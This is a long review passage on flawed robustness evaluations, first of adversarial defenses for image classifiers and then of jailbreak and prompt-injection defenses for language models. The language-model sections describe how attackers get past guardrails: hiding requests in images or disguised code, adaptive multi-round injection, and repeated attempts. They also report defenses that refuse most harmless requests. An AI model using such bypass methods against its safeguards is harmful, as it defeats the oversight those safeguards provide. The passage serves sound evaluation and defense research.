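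### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three forms of gradient masking, each with its own correction. In the first form, some step of the defense has no usable derivative. Rounding is one example, and thermometer encoding is another. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and each digit flips abruptly at a threshold. Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt flips with gradual ramps, but only when computing the gradient, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the attacker also uses the ramps when computing the model's answer, the attack targets a different model and works far less well, or not at all.

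The second form comes from randomness. If a defense resizes each image at random, the gradient changes with every draw, and a single draw may point almost anywhere. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the random error has a standard deviation of 10. One draw then gives the right direction only 54% of the time, but the average of 400 draws gives it 98% of the time. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the defense's randomness at every step, a method called expectation over transformation:

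$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[f_r(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f_{r_j}(x)$$

The team behind the random-resizing defense tested it with images fitted to a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. An attack that averaged over fresh patterns at every step broke the defense. Ten random draws per step were enough to break another defense, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Carlini and colleagues explain that a huge number of possible random choices need not help the defender, because an image that fools the model under a moderate number of draws often fools it under the others too.

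Averaging can also help when a defense has no randomness. In the k-winners-take-all defense, each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss jumps abruptly and its local gradient is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step to estimate the loss's overall slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the strongest version of the defense from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

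Very deep computation causes the third form. To compute a gradient, a computer multiplies the derivatives of every step between the image and the answer. If each of 100 steps halves the result, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about $10^{30}$, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, the gradient grows by a factor of about $4 \times 10^{17}$. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both clean an image through many such steps. One way for an attacker to skip the cleaning process when computing gradients is to search only among images that it would leave unchanged. BPDA was enough to attack PixelDefend. Newer defenses clean images with diffusion models, which remove noise over many steps. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the usual software computed incorrect gradients for these defenses, and a tool called DiffBreak computes them correctly.

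Rounding can cause the same problem in a shallow network. In one defense that Tramèr and colleagues tested, the top class had a score near 0 and the others had scores near −200. Converting these scores to probabilities involves $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for the number format most networks use. The model's confidence can then round to exactly 100%, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. When Tramèr and colleagues directly attacked the distances used to compute the scores, accuracy fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

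Researchers can overstate a defense's security without intending to. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in undefended classifiers for marks on voting ballots and traces them to the limits of computer arithmetic. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in a fully differentiable model. A team could therefore add a harmless-looking component, see measured robustness rise, and have no reason to suspect that the component had broken the test.

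### Usable gradients, wrong attack

An attack can also fail when the gradients are fine. The best example is the set of adversarially trained detectors mentioned earlier, one for each class. In one version, the model picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its developers designed an attack to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. If the attack raises both by 4, its objective improves from 2 to 6, but the correct class still wins with a score of 9. Even a perfect search could maximize this objective without fooling the model. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others. They had expected the defense to survive, and they write that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". This is the strongest single case for the view that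 honest, competent people get evaluations wrong.

Other mistakes are much simpler. One ensemble's developers ran PGD for only ten steps and reported 48% accuracy. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%, and repeating a different kind of attack a few times reduced it to zero.

Some teams attack only one part of the system. A defense called the robust sparse Fourier transform compresses an image before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression undid them. They claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. When Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression and the classifier together,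 the attack needed to change about 15 pixels, the same as with no defense.

An adaptive attack can also adapt to the wrong thing. Mixup Inference tried to account for its defense's randomness by averaging the finished results of several attacks. But each of those attacks had failed, so their average was unlikely to succeed. Averaging the gradients at each step would have been better. ME-Net designed two attacks specifically for its defense, and both did worse than the ordinary one.

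Careful authors can also inherit errors from their tools. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model, and so discarded adversarial examples it had already found.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Many of these failures are visible in the results, because some patterns are impossible if the attack is working. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones. They do worse in the one-pixel example, where an attacker who cannot see the gradient can query the model at 0.48 and 0.58, see the score rise by 0.1, and conclude that the pixel should get darker. The white-box attack also did worse in the thermometer encoding paper, leaving accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made for a different model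 reduced it to 67%.

Accuracy should also fall to chance as the cap grows. If the attacker in the example may choose any brightness, the classifier gets almost half the range wrong, yet plain PGD stays at 0.53 and measured robustness is perfect. For real images, a cap of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier with ten equally common classes can do better than about 10%.

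Random guessing should not beat a gradient-based search either. In the example, a tenth of the allowed range fools the model, so 50 random tries would almost certainly find a wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues also list it as a warning sign when single-step attacks beat repeated ones. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more direct check on a defense that compresses images. Replacing the gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack, which suggests the gradient contained almost no useful information.

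These signs can miss problems. Black-box attacks do poorly against randomized models, so their failure against a defense like ME-Net is weak evidence that it is secure. The signs may also raise false alarms. Pintor and colleagues turned six common failures into automatic checks, which flagged problems in seven published evaluations and in neither of two sound ones, but others had already shown six of the seven to be wrong. They then ran the checks on six other published models, most of them from a public leaderboard. On some images, all six models failed the check that lets an attack change the image without limit. Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable but did not report an attack that lowered the models' accuracy.

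### Why the same errors come back

There is good evidence that authors try to evaluate their defenses well. In his talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini credited the 2018 conference papers with a "serious effort to evaluate" and noted that evaluation took up about half of most of them. The people who break defenses also make mistakes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested a defense that combines a model's views of an image at several resolutions. Four of them, including Carlini and Tramèr, had published an earlier version of the evaluation with a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the cap. Their attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the cap from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Stanislav Fort,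 who co-developed the defense, found the error.

The corrected attack still reduced accuracy from 62% to 11%, and the details weaken the view that evaluation is simply too hard. The defense had been tested with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, but plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy further, to 54%. Removing an unusual averaging rule during the search lowered it to 33%, and averaging over the randomness lowered it to 28%. More steps and a different loss accounted for most of the remaining drop. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques. They also ran a published test that rebuilds the model's last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack code found these examples for only 60% of the images, so its developers could have learned that their attack was too weak without inventing a better one.

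In 2020, Carlini complained that defenses were "failing in just the same way as before", in papers that argued at length that they were not. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced signs of gradient masking to a one-line bug, six years after Athalye and colleagues had described gradient masking in detail. The problem has also spread to other fields. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds that researchers working on defenses against the reconstruction of training images have "recreated" it by altering gradients and then testing with fixed attacks.

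The difficulty of evaluation can explain some of this recurrence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it, so knowing how earlier defenses failed does not tell a team which attack it needs to test its own. The difficulty can also explain why papers deny gradient masking, because a team that has read about it will run the standard checks, pass them, and sincerely report that it has ruled it out. Such checks are now routine. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) shows that attacks on its defense get stronger with more steps and a larger cap on the perturbation. *DRIFT* (2025) shows that its gradients neither vanish nor explode and that they correctly predict the effect of very small changes to the input.

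A defense can pass the second kind of check and still mask gradients. In the one-pixel example, suppose the score drops slightly as brightness rises within each rounding interval, then jumps up at the start of the next. The gradient is nonzero and predicts small changes perfectly, but it sends PGD up towards 0.63, away from the wrong answer at 0.44. An honest denial of gradient masking could therefore be wrong, though this example is not evidence against *DRIFT* itself, which also used BPDA and averaging.

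Other errors are harder to blame on technical difficulty. Running PGD for 250 steps instead of ten takes only computer time, whereas finding the flaw in the detectors' objective took insight. The paper on the error-correcting codes ensemble ruled out gradient masking because accuracy fell to near zero as the cap grew. No new attack was needed to see the problem, since the paper's own figure showed nearly 40% accuracy at a cap of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image gray.

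The work was also modest, at least for experts. The 2020 study took less than three weeks of one person's time per defense, whereas the author in Carlini's example spent six months building one. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical", since the tools already existed. By 2020 nearly all defense papers included an adaptive attack, so authors knew they were expected to attack their own work. Lack of skill can explain why many of those attacks were badly designed, but it is a poor explanation for stopping an attack after ten steps.

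## The view that language models made security harder to define and to measure

The weak tests described so far mostly concern image classifiers, where researchers at least agree on what counts as a failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that researchers no longer have this agreement with language models. In their view, the problems are now less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate, and another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". They presented a version of the paper at the ICML conference in 2026 under a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Carlini and Tramèr are two of the four authors.

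### What counts as a failure

The security claim for an image classifier defense specifies a limit on pixel changes, and each image has one correct label, so anyone can check whether an attack succeeded. The claim for a jailbreak defense is something like "no input will produce harmful output". "Harmful" has no formal definition, and Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

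It is also hard to define which inputs count as attacks. An attacker who pastes a harmful passage into a chat and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing. Another may split a dangerous request into several questions that each look harmless. Two careful teams could disagree about whether either of these is a jailbreak, and would then report different success rates for the same model.

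Machine unlearning also became harder to define and measure with language models. Researchers once defined it as removing the influence of one training example, and they could compare the result with a model trained without that example. With language models, the aim is usually to remove a whole topic, such as bioweapons, while keeping general knowledge of biology. Nobody can say exactly where knowledge of bioweapons ends and general biology begins, and training a comparison model is very expensive.

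Rando and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is still hard to define what a chatbot must never reveal, and to test that it never does. They are replying to researchers who think language models made the task simpler, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the input, while an image classifier must say "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat.

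### Fixed lists and borrowed attacks

Attacks on text are also harder to automate than attacks on images. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount, as they can a pixel, so a gradient gives only a rough hint about which words to try. The best-known gradient attack on language models, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a short string of gibberish for a single request.

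No formula measures harmfulness directly, so GCG searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its answer with words such as "Sure, here is". A model may begin that way and then refuse, or it may comply with a different opening.

With image classifiers, an algorithm that needed little compute could break most defenses better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues think researchers expected the same of language models and were slow to notice that it wasn't true. Strong automated attacks were scarce and needed a lot of compute, so researchers settled for one or both of two substitutes.

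Many papers test defenses against a static set of jailbreaks or injections from earlier work. Developers often patch or retrain their models once an attack becomes public, so a current model may resist much of the set before anyone adds a defense, and the paper then credits the defense with the result. Static sets also leave out the rewording an attacker would try after a filter blocks a phrase.

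Other papers run a generic attack such as GCG, unchanged and with little compute. The attack searches for new prompts, which looks more rigorous, but it may search only for the kinds that the defense already blocks. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. R2D2 also holds up fairly well against other attacks that try to make the model start its reply with the same words, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. A paper that tested only GCG-type attacks would have reported a strong defense.

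Small errors in the attack code can also make a defense look more secure than it is. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, filtering and numerical precision, and the attack's success rate varied from 71% to 85%. In another experiment, mishandling an invisible space at the start of the target text cut the attack's success by 28%. Such spaces usually can't be seen in the printed output, so a team could easily miss the mistake.

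### How many tries the attacker gets

A low success rate per attempt can hide a high overall risk. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the standard formula. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, 9.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Two papers could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same model, and a reader who compared the figures would wrongly infer a difference in security. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about the relative safety of AI systems rest on comparisons of this kind, or on measurements that do not capture what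 they are supposed to.

The formula assumes that every request is equally easy to attack. Suppose instead that attacks succeed 10% of the time on ten of 100 requests and never on the other 90. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each request, the attacker has succeeded on about ten requests, not the 63 that the formula predicts.

Real systems seem to fall in between. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a strong prompt injection got past this 2025 model 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in 100. The formula would predict 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Repetition helped the attacker a great deal, but less than if every case had been equally vulnerable.

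Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the expected success rate is then approximately

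$$1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on both parameters. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are nearly immune, so extra attempts help slowly. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the spelling and formatting of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

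Attempts also stop being independent once the attacker learns from failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML, has three language models attack one another in 21 tasks. In one task, the defending model assesses a company's suppliers, and the attacker controls one supplier's answers to a questionnaire. The attacker wins if that supplier gets a security score of at least 70. It has up to 15 rounds and sees the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defender starts afresh each round.

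| Defending model | Attack success, first round only | Attack success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same 945 recorded contests and differ only in where the scoring stops. Success was still rising at round 15, so neither column is an upper limit. (The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds, but the later version revised those figures.)

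In a follow-up on three tasks, Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers 15 attempts each but let only one group see what had happened before. That group won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. A paper that tests a defense with 15 fixed prompts and a paper that lets an attacker revise one prompt 15 times would both report a budget of 15, yet the second test is much harder. When the defending model could also remember earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57% to 31%. An attacker who can open a new chat whenever one goes badly would face the weaker defender, the one without that memory.

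### Who decides that an attack worked

Testers can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so they usually score them with a program. Early studies searched each answer for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counted everything else as a successful attack. Later studies use a second language model, called a judge, to judge whether the answer is harmful.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three models. When scored by keyword matching, this attack succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight attacks tested. When scored by a stricter language-model judge, it succeeded 2.7% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight. When they read one model's answers, they found that 31 of 50 had just translated the request back into English.

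A judge can favor a defense that resembles it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 test prompts, and the judge recognizes 80 of them. If the defense uses the same judge to filter the model's output, it blocks those 80. The judge then scores the remaining 20 as harmless, so the paper reports an attack success rate of 0% when the true rate is 20%. A different filter might also block 80 answers but make unrelated mistakes. The judge would recognize about 16 of the 20 that got through, so that paper would report 16%, although the two filters are equally good.

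Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve this. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. When three of the judges had misjudged an answer, the fourth judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

The same study found that the judges did little better than chance on a balanced set of answers. However, people labeled only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, and they would probably have agreed with most of the scores that judge gave to safe answers. The result therefore applies only to flagged answers, and the study could not measure how many harmful answers the first judge had missed. It also did not test any specific defenses.

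Most of the errors it did find make attacks look more successful than they are. Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker with 100 attempts per request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 unaltered harmful requests to an old Llama model 100 times each, the measured success rate was 100% with keyword matching and 50% with the stricter judge. Some of that 50% is probably real, since a model that refuses once may comply later, but part of it could be judging error.

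Unreliable judges are better evidence that published rates are noisy than that defense papers overstate security. A judge that flags too many answers as harmful makes a defense look worse than it is. The bias reliably favors the defense only when the judge and the defense miss the same things, and none of these studies measures how often that happens in published work. As a low-effort precaution, Beyer and colleagues recommend reading about 100 answers by hand whenever a paper introduces a new attack or defense.

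### Useless defenses and changing models

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. Image classifiers were judged by robust accuracy, which counts correct answers, so a useless classifier scored badly. For language models, testers have to measure usefulness separately, but Beyer and colleagues found that few defense papers fully reported how many harmless requests the defended model refused. *0%, 45%, or 99%* reports that, among the defenses tested on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

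Many of the most widely used models are also closed, and their developers can change them without notice. If a defense is tested in March and its undefended baseline was tested in January, a change to the model may account for some of the measured improvement. A later team that fails to reproduce the result can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the model had changed. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the measured benefit of one defense on GPT-4o-mini was 15 percentage points in one round of data collection and 28 in another. Chance could explain some of that difference, because samples in this field are small. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the true rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 58%.

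### One guardrail, three results

The main experiment in *0%, 45%, or 99%* measures how many refusals come from a guardrail and how many from the chatbot model behind it. Either the guardrail blocks a request, or the request gets through and the model declines it. Papers usually report only the total. The two are easy to separate because this kind of guardrail returns a fixed message in place of the model's answer, and the request never reaches the model. The researchers counted exact copies of that message as the guardrail's refusals and used a judge to count the model's own.

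Researchers tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text, in front of two open models that accept text and images. In one setting, they wrote a harmful request plainly inside a picture and sent it with a harmless line of text. In the others, they sent the request as disguised text, either hiding its words in reverse order inside a computer program or restating it in formal logic. They gave the guardrail either the disguised text, as in real use, or the original request.

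| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by the guardrail, out of 100 | Guardrail's share of refusals | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless line of text, with the request in a picture | 0 | 0% | 7% on one model, 59% on the other |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 41% to 45% | 25% to 48% |
| The original request, which the attacker had hidden | 98 | 99% | 1% |

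The guardrail blocked all 100 harmful requests when they were sent as plain text. When the same requests were sent as pictures, it blocked none of them because it never received the pictures, and it blocked no harmless pictures for the same reason. Whether this caused harm depended on the model behind the guardrail. One model refused most of the requests on its own, so the system looked safe. The other answered most of them, and attacks succeeded 59% of the time with the guardrail and 60% without it. A guardrail that also reads images cut the success rate to 2%.

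The setup in the last row of the table cannot occur in real use, because a defender who could read the hidden request would already have defeated the disguise. That row's results make the guardrail look far more useful than it is. Compared with no defense, WildGuard lowered attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the original request, but by 9 to 20 points when given what the attacker sent.

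A careful researcher could produce the unrealistic result by accident. ECSO, another defense in the study, has the model classify its own first answer as harmful or safe. If the model classifies it as harmful, ECSO has it describe the attached image in words and then answer again without the image. Every step after the first answer repeats the user's question. The released code the researchers worked from has a single field for that question, which is enough for an ordinary attack because the attacker sends the request exactly as it appears in the test file. When an attack disguises the request, the text sent differs from the request in the file, and the field can hold only one of them. Anyone who reuses the code unchanged and fills the field from the test file therefore gives ECSO the request that the attack was meant to hide.

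When ECSO was given the hidden request in plain form, it lowered attack success by 8 to 38 points on the two open models. Without the plain request, the change ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none of the four results was statistically significant. The researchers then supplied the request to one step at a time. In the two conditions where the full effect was largest, most of it came from the last step, where the model writes its new answer, contrary to their prediction that the request would mainly help ECSO recognize harm. At that step the model was answering the plain request, which it readily refuses, so the test no longer involved the disguised attack.

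The effect does not occur with every defense. SemanticSmooth, which rewords the incoming text several times and picks among the model's answers, did equally well either way. In one condition it cut attack success from 57% to 2%.

A stronger attack would not expose this error. If someone invented a better disguise, a guardrail tested on the original request would still block 98 out of 100, because it never receives the disguised version, but in real use it would probably block fewer. Finding the mistake requires checking which text reaches each part of the defense. Nearly all the advice on testing that followed the failures of image defenses is about strengthening the attacker, and following it would not reveal a test that helps the defender.

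It is not clear how many published results contain this error. The researchers read the code of four other test programs and a popular benchmark. The benchmark stores the original request and the attacker's text side by side without marking which is which, so the mistake is easy to make. But one of the programs has an extra field it never uses, one tests a defense that reads only the model's output, and one keeps the two texts separate. The researchers can point to only one actual case, ECSO in their own experiments, and they describe a hazard rather than a field-wide error. The shares in the table also come from one guardrail and two fairly small models.

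### Narrower goals and human testers

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) accepts much of Rando and colleagues' diagnosis and proposes that researchers choose clearer questions by working on parts of the problem they can measure, with open models and shared benchmarks. Rando and colleagues largely agree. They want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real danger, for which a vague definition may be good enough, or to advance scientific understanding, for which it is not. For the second purpose, a researcher could limit the attacker to a prefix of fixed length or to small changes in a sentence. Such a limit would serve the same purpose as the pixel cap and have the same weakness, since real attackers would ignore it.

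Success is easier to define for prompt injection, because a tester can check whether the assistant deleted the file or sent the email. Even so, the results depend on the exact rule for counting a successful attack. Jain and colleagues scored their contests by fixed rules, without a judge, and counted 108 successful attacks. A broader rule, which also counted forbidden text inside quotations and refusals, gave 152. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more secure than GPT-5.4 under the first rule but less secure under the second.

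Vague goals can't be the main cause of overstatement. Defenses against prompt injection have clearer goals than defenses against jailbreaks, but Nasr and colleagues broke both kinds. Image defenses had the clearest goals of all, and their papers overstated robustness too. Vagueness does make errors harder to prove, because the team behind a broken jailbreak defense can argue that the output was not really harmful, whereas the team behind a broken image defense could look at the altered picture and concede.

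Beyer and colleagues raise another objection to their own position, that a field can advance even with poor measurements. For example, image generators improved quickly although researchers had long criticized the standard scores for image quality. The comparison is weak, because anyone can see that a generated picture has improved, while a sound defense and a broken one look the same until somebody finds the right attack. Rando and colleagues grant that newer language models are probably harder than older ones to break with typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

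Human attackers can make up for some of the weakness of automated search. They invent stories, pose as officials and change tactics mid-conversation, all of which are hard to write as a formula. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people outdid the automated search. Language models that act as attackers can use some of the same tricks, but Jain and colleagues note that these models sometimes refuse to write an attack, which makes the defender look safer.

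However, human testing is expensive and hard to repeat, and its results depend on who takes part. Any team can run AutoAttack on a new image defense and compare the score with earlier ones, but nobody can bring back the same people, with the same skills and no memory of the last test, to attack the next language-model defense.

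## The view that researchers are rewarded for weak tests

Some evaluations, like the attack that ran for only ten steps, may stop too early because a stronger test could only have hurt the paper. In his 2020 essay, Carlini writes that someone who has spent six months building a defense "has no reason to seriously try and break" it. If the attempt succeeds, the work becomes unpublishable, because conferences do not want negative results.

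In Carlini's account, a strong attack takes a lot of time, nobody requires one, and authors with limited time spend it elsewhere. He does not accuse anyone of planning a bad evaluation. Incentives are only one of the three causes he lists, and the others are the difficulty of evaluation and a shortage of qualified reviewers.

### What a successful attack is worth

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that the whole field has this problem. Reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's significance and novelty, but these are hard to assess, so they rely on its performance score instead. This makes it hard to publish a new method that fails to beat existing ones. Karl and colleagues think it is easier to publish evidence that an existing method works less well than people believed.

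For defenses, this means that a team gains a paper by breaking somebody else's published defense but loses one by breaking its own before publication. Zhang (2026) goes further in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, arguing that the field rewards attacks more than defenses in general. The people who propose a defense have the most to lose by finding its weaknesses, yet Nasr and colleagues point out that they are often in the best position to find them.

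The complaint predates most of the defenses in the record. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described papers that credited gains to a new component when careful tuning had produced them. They suggested, explicitly as speculation, that reviewers had come to excuse weak arguments when the results were strong. Reviewers might accept a flawed paper with good results because rejecting it would not guarantee that anyone fixed the flaws before the next conference.

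Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For a defense paper, the answer is often yes, because a carelessly tuned attack gives the defense a higher score.

### How selection alone produces overstatement

Published papers can overstate robustness even if no author responds to these incentives. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 teams each build a defense. Ten defenses have a true robust accuracy of 65%, and the other 90 have 45%. Half the teams in each group happen to use a weak test that adds 30 percentage points to the accuracy they report. Conferences accept any paper that reports 60% or more.

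| Projects | True robustness | Test | Reported robustness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | Sound | 65% | Accept |
| 5 | 65% | Weak | 95% | Accept |
| 45 | 45% | Sound | 45% | Reject |
| 45 | 45% | Weak | 75% | Accept |

The conferences accept 55 papers, 45 of which would fall below the bar on a sound re-test. The average overstatement is 15 points across all 100 projects but about 27 points among the accepted papers. Half the teams tested their defense properly, but only five of the accepted papers contain a sound test, so someone who read only the published papers would conclude that almost no one in the field knew how to test a defense.

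The size of the effect depends on whether the weak test raises poor defenses' scores enough for acceptance. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. The average gap was 20.1 points on one model and 11.5 on another, or 15.8 overall. If the weak test in the example added 15.8 points, the poor defenses would report 60.8% and conferences would accept the same 55 papers. Those papers would overstate their security by about 14 points on average, compared with 8 across all projects. If the test added 11.5 points, the poor defenses would report 56.5%, conferences would reject all 90, and selection would add nothing to the average overstatement.

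Selection can also change how people work. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) argues that methods that lead to publication spread through a field, much as traits spread in biology, even if no one cheats or consciously plans it. In the example, teams with a weak test publish every time and teams with a sound one publish a tenth of the time. If each of the next 100 teams copied its test from a randomly chosen accepted paper, about 91 would use the weak one.

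*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) replies that this outcome is not inevitable. In its model, labs can put effort into theory to choose ideas that are more likely to be right, and under some conditions the pressure to publish then favors good work. In the example, if 50 of the 100 defenses were truly 65% robust, the conferences would accept 75 papers and 25 of those would fall short, a third instead of more than four fifths. But defense builders probably can't choose ideas this well, since the defenses that later broke had seemed convincing to their builders and to the reviewers.

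### Evidence that good results get published

The best measurements come from neighboring fields. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers that made the comparison, 76 claimed that the new method outperformed the standard one. In 60 of those 76, the comparison was unfair to the standard method. Some papers ran it at a much higher accuracy than the new method achieved, which makes it slow, and others chose an inefficient version. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger standard method, which outperformed the new method in seven. Papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains.

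McGreivy and Hakim also looked for selective reporting. Physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique, are known to be slower than standard methods on these problems. In a random sample of 60 papers that use the technique, five (8%) mentioned its speed relative to a standard method in the abstract, and seven mentioned it anywhere. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 (80%) put it in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, but not proof. It shows what authors choose to write, rather than what conferences choose to accept. McGreivy and Hakim also blame part of the problem on ignorance, since machine learning researchers often don't know which numerical method is the best comparison.

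*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews SMOTE, a family of techniques that invent extra examples of a rare category to balance a dataset. It found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a new version report that their version is the best overall. They can't all be right, and in every later study that includes an earlier winner, the new proposal beats it. The one paper that found no advantage over simple methods was also the only one with a plan registered in advance. That paper is a preprint, so it does not show that a conference would have accepted the result.

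Psychology offers evidence closer to an experiment, because some journals accept a study based on its plan and guarantee publication whatever the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of papers with the guarantee did. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for the guaranteed format, so publication bias may not account for all of this very large gap.

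*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) raises a more innocent possibility, that negative results are rare because they are harder to establish. If a new translation method does badly, the cause may be a bug or poor tuning, and the idea may still be good. This argument doesn't apply to defenses, because one working attack refutes a defense. It is harder to show that a defense works, since a failed attack proves little.

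### What submission records could show

None of this measures whether conferences favor overstated defenses. At least one conference, ICLR, publishes the records needed to find out, including reviews and decisions for rejected papers. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) used 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025, and notes that NeurIPS releases records only for accepted papers. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions and found that factors other than scientific novelty affect acceptance. It examined factors such as writing quality, timing and author-reviewer exchanges, but not how much robustness a defense paper claimed.

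A direct test would take all the defenses submitted to a conference over a few years, compare the robustness claimed in accepted and rejected papers, and re-test a sample of both. In the invented example, every rejected paper is accurate. If real rejected papers overstated their results as much as accepted ones, selection by conferences would be a poor explanation. The result would probably be hard to interpret, because the rejected papers would also include the obviously flawed defenses that Carlini mentions. The researchers would need the conference's own archive, since *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds that 71% of papers rejected at ICLR disappear from the scholarly record. Even that archive would not include defenses that teams broke themselves and never submitted.

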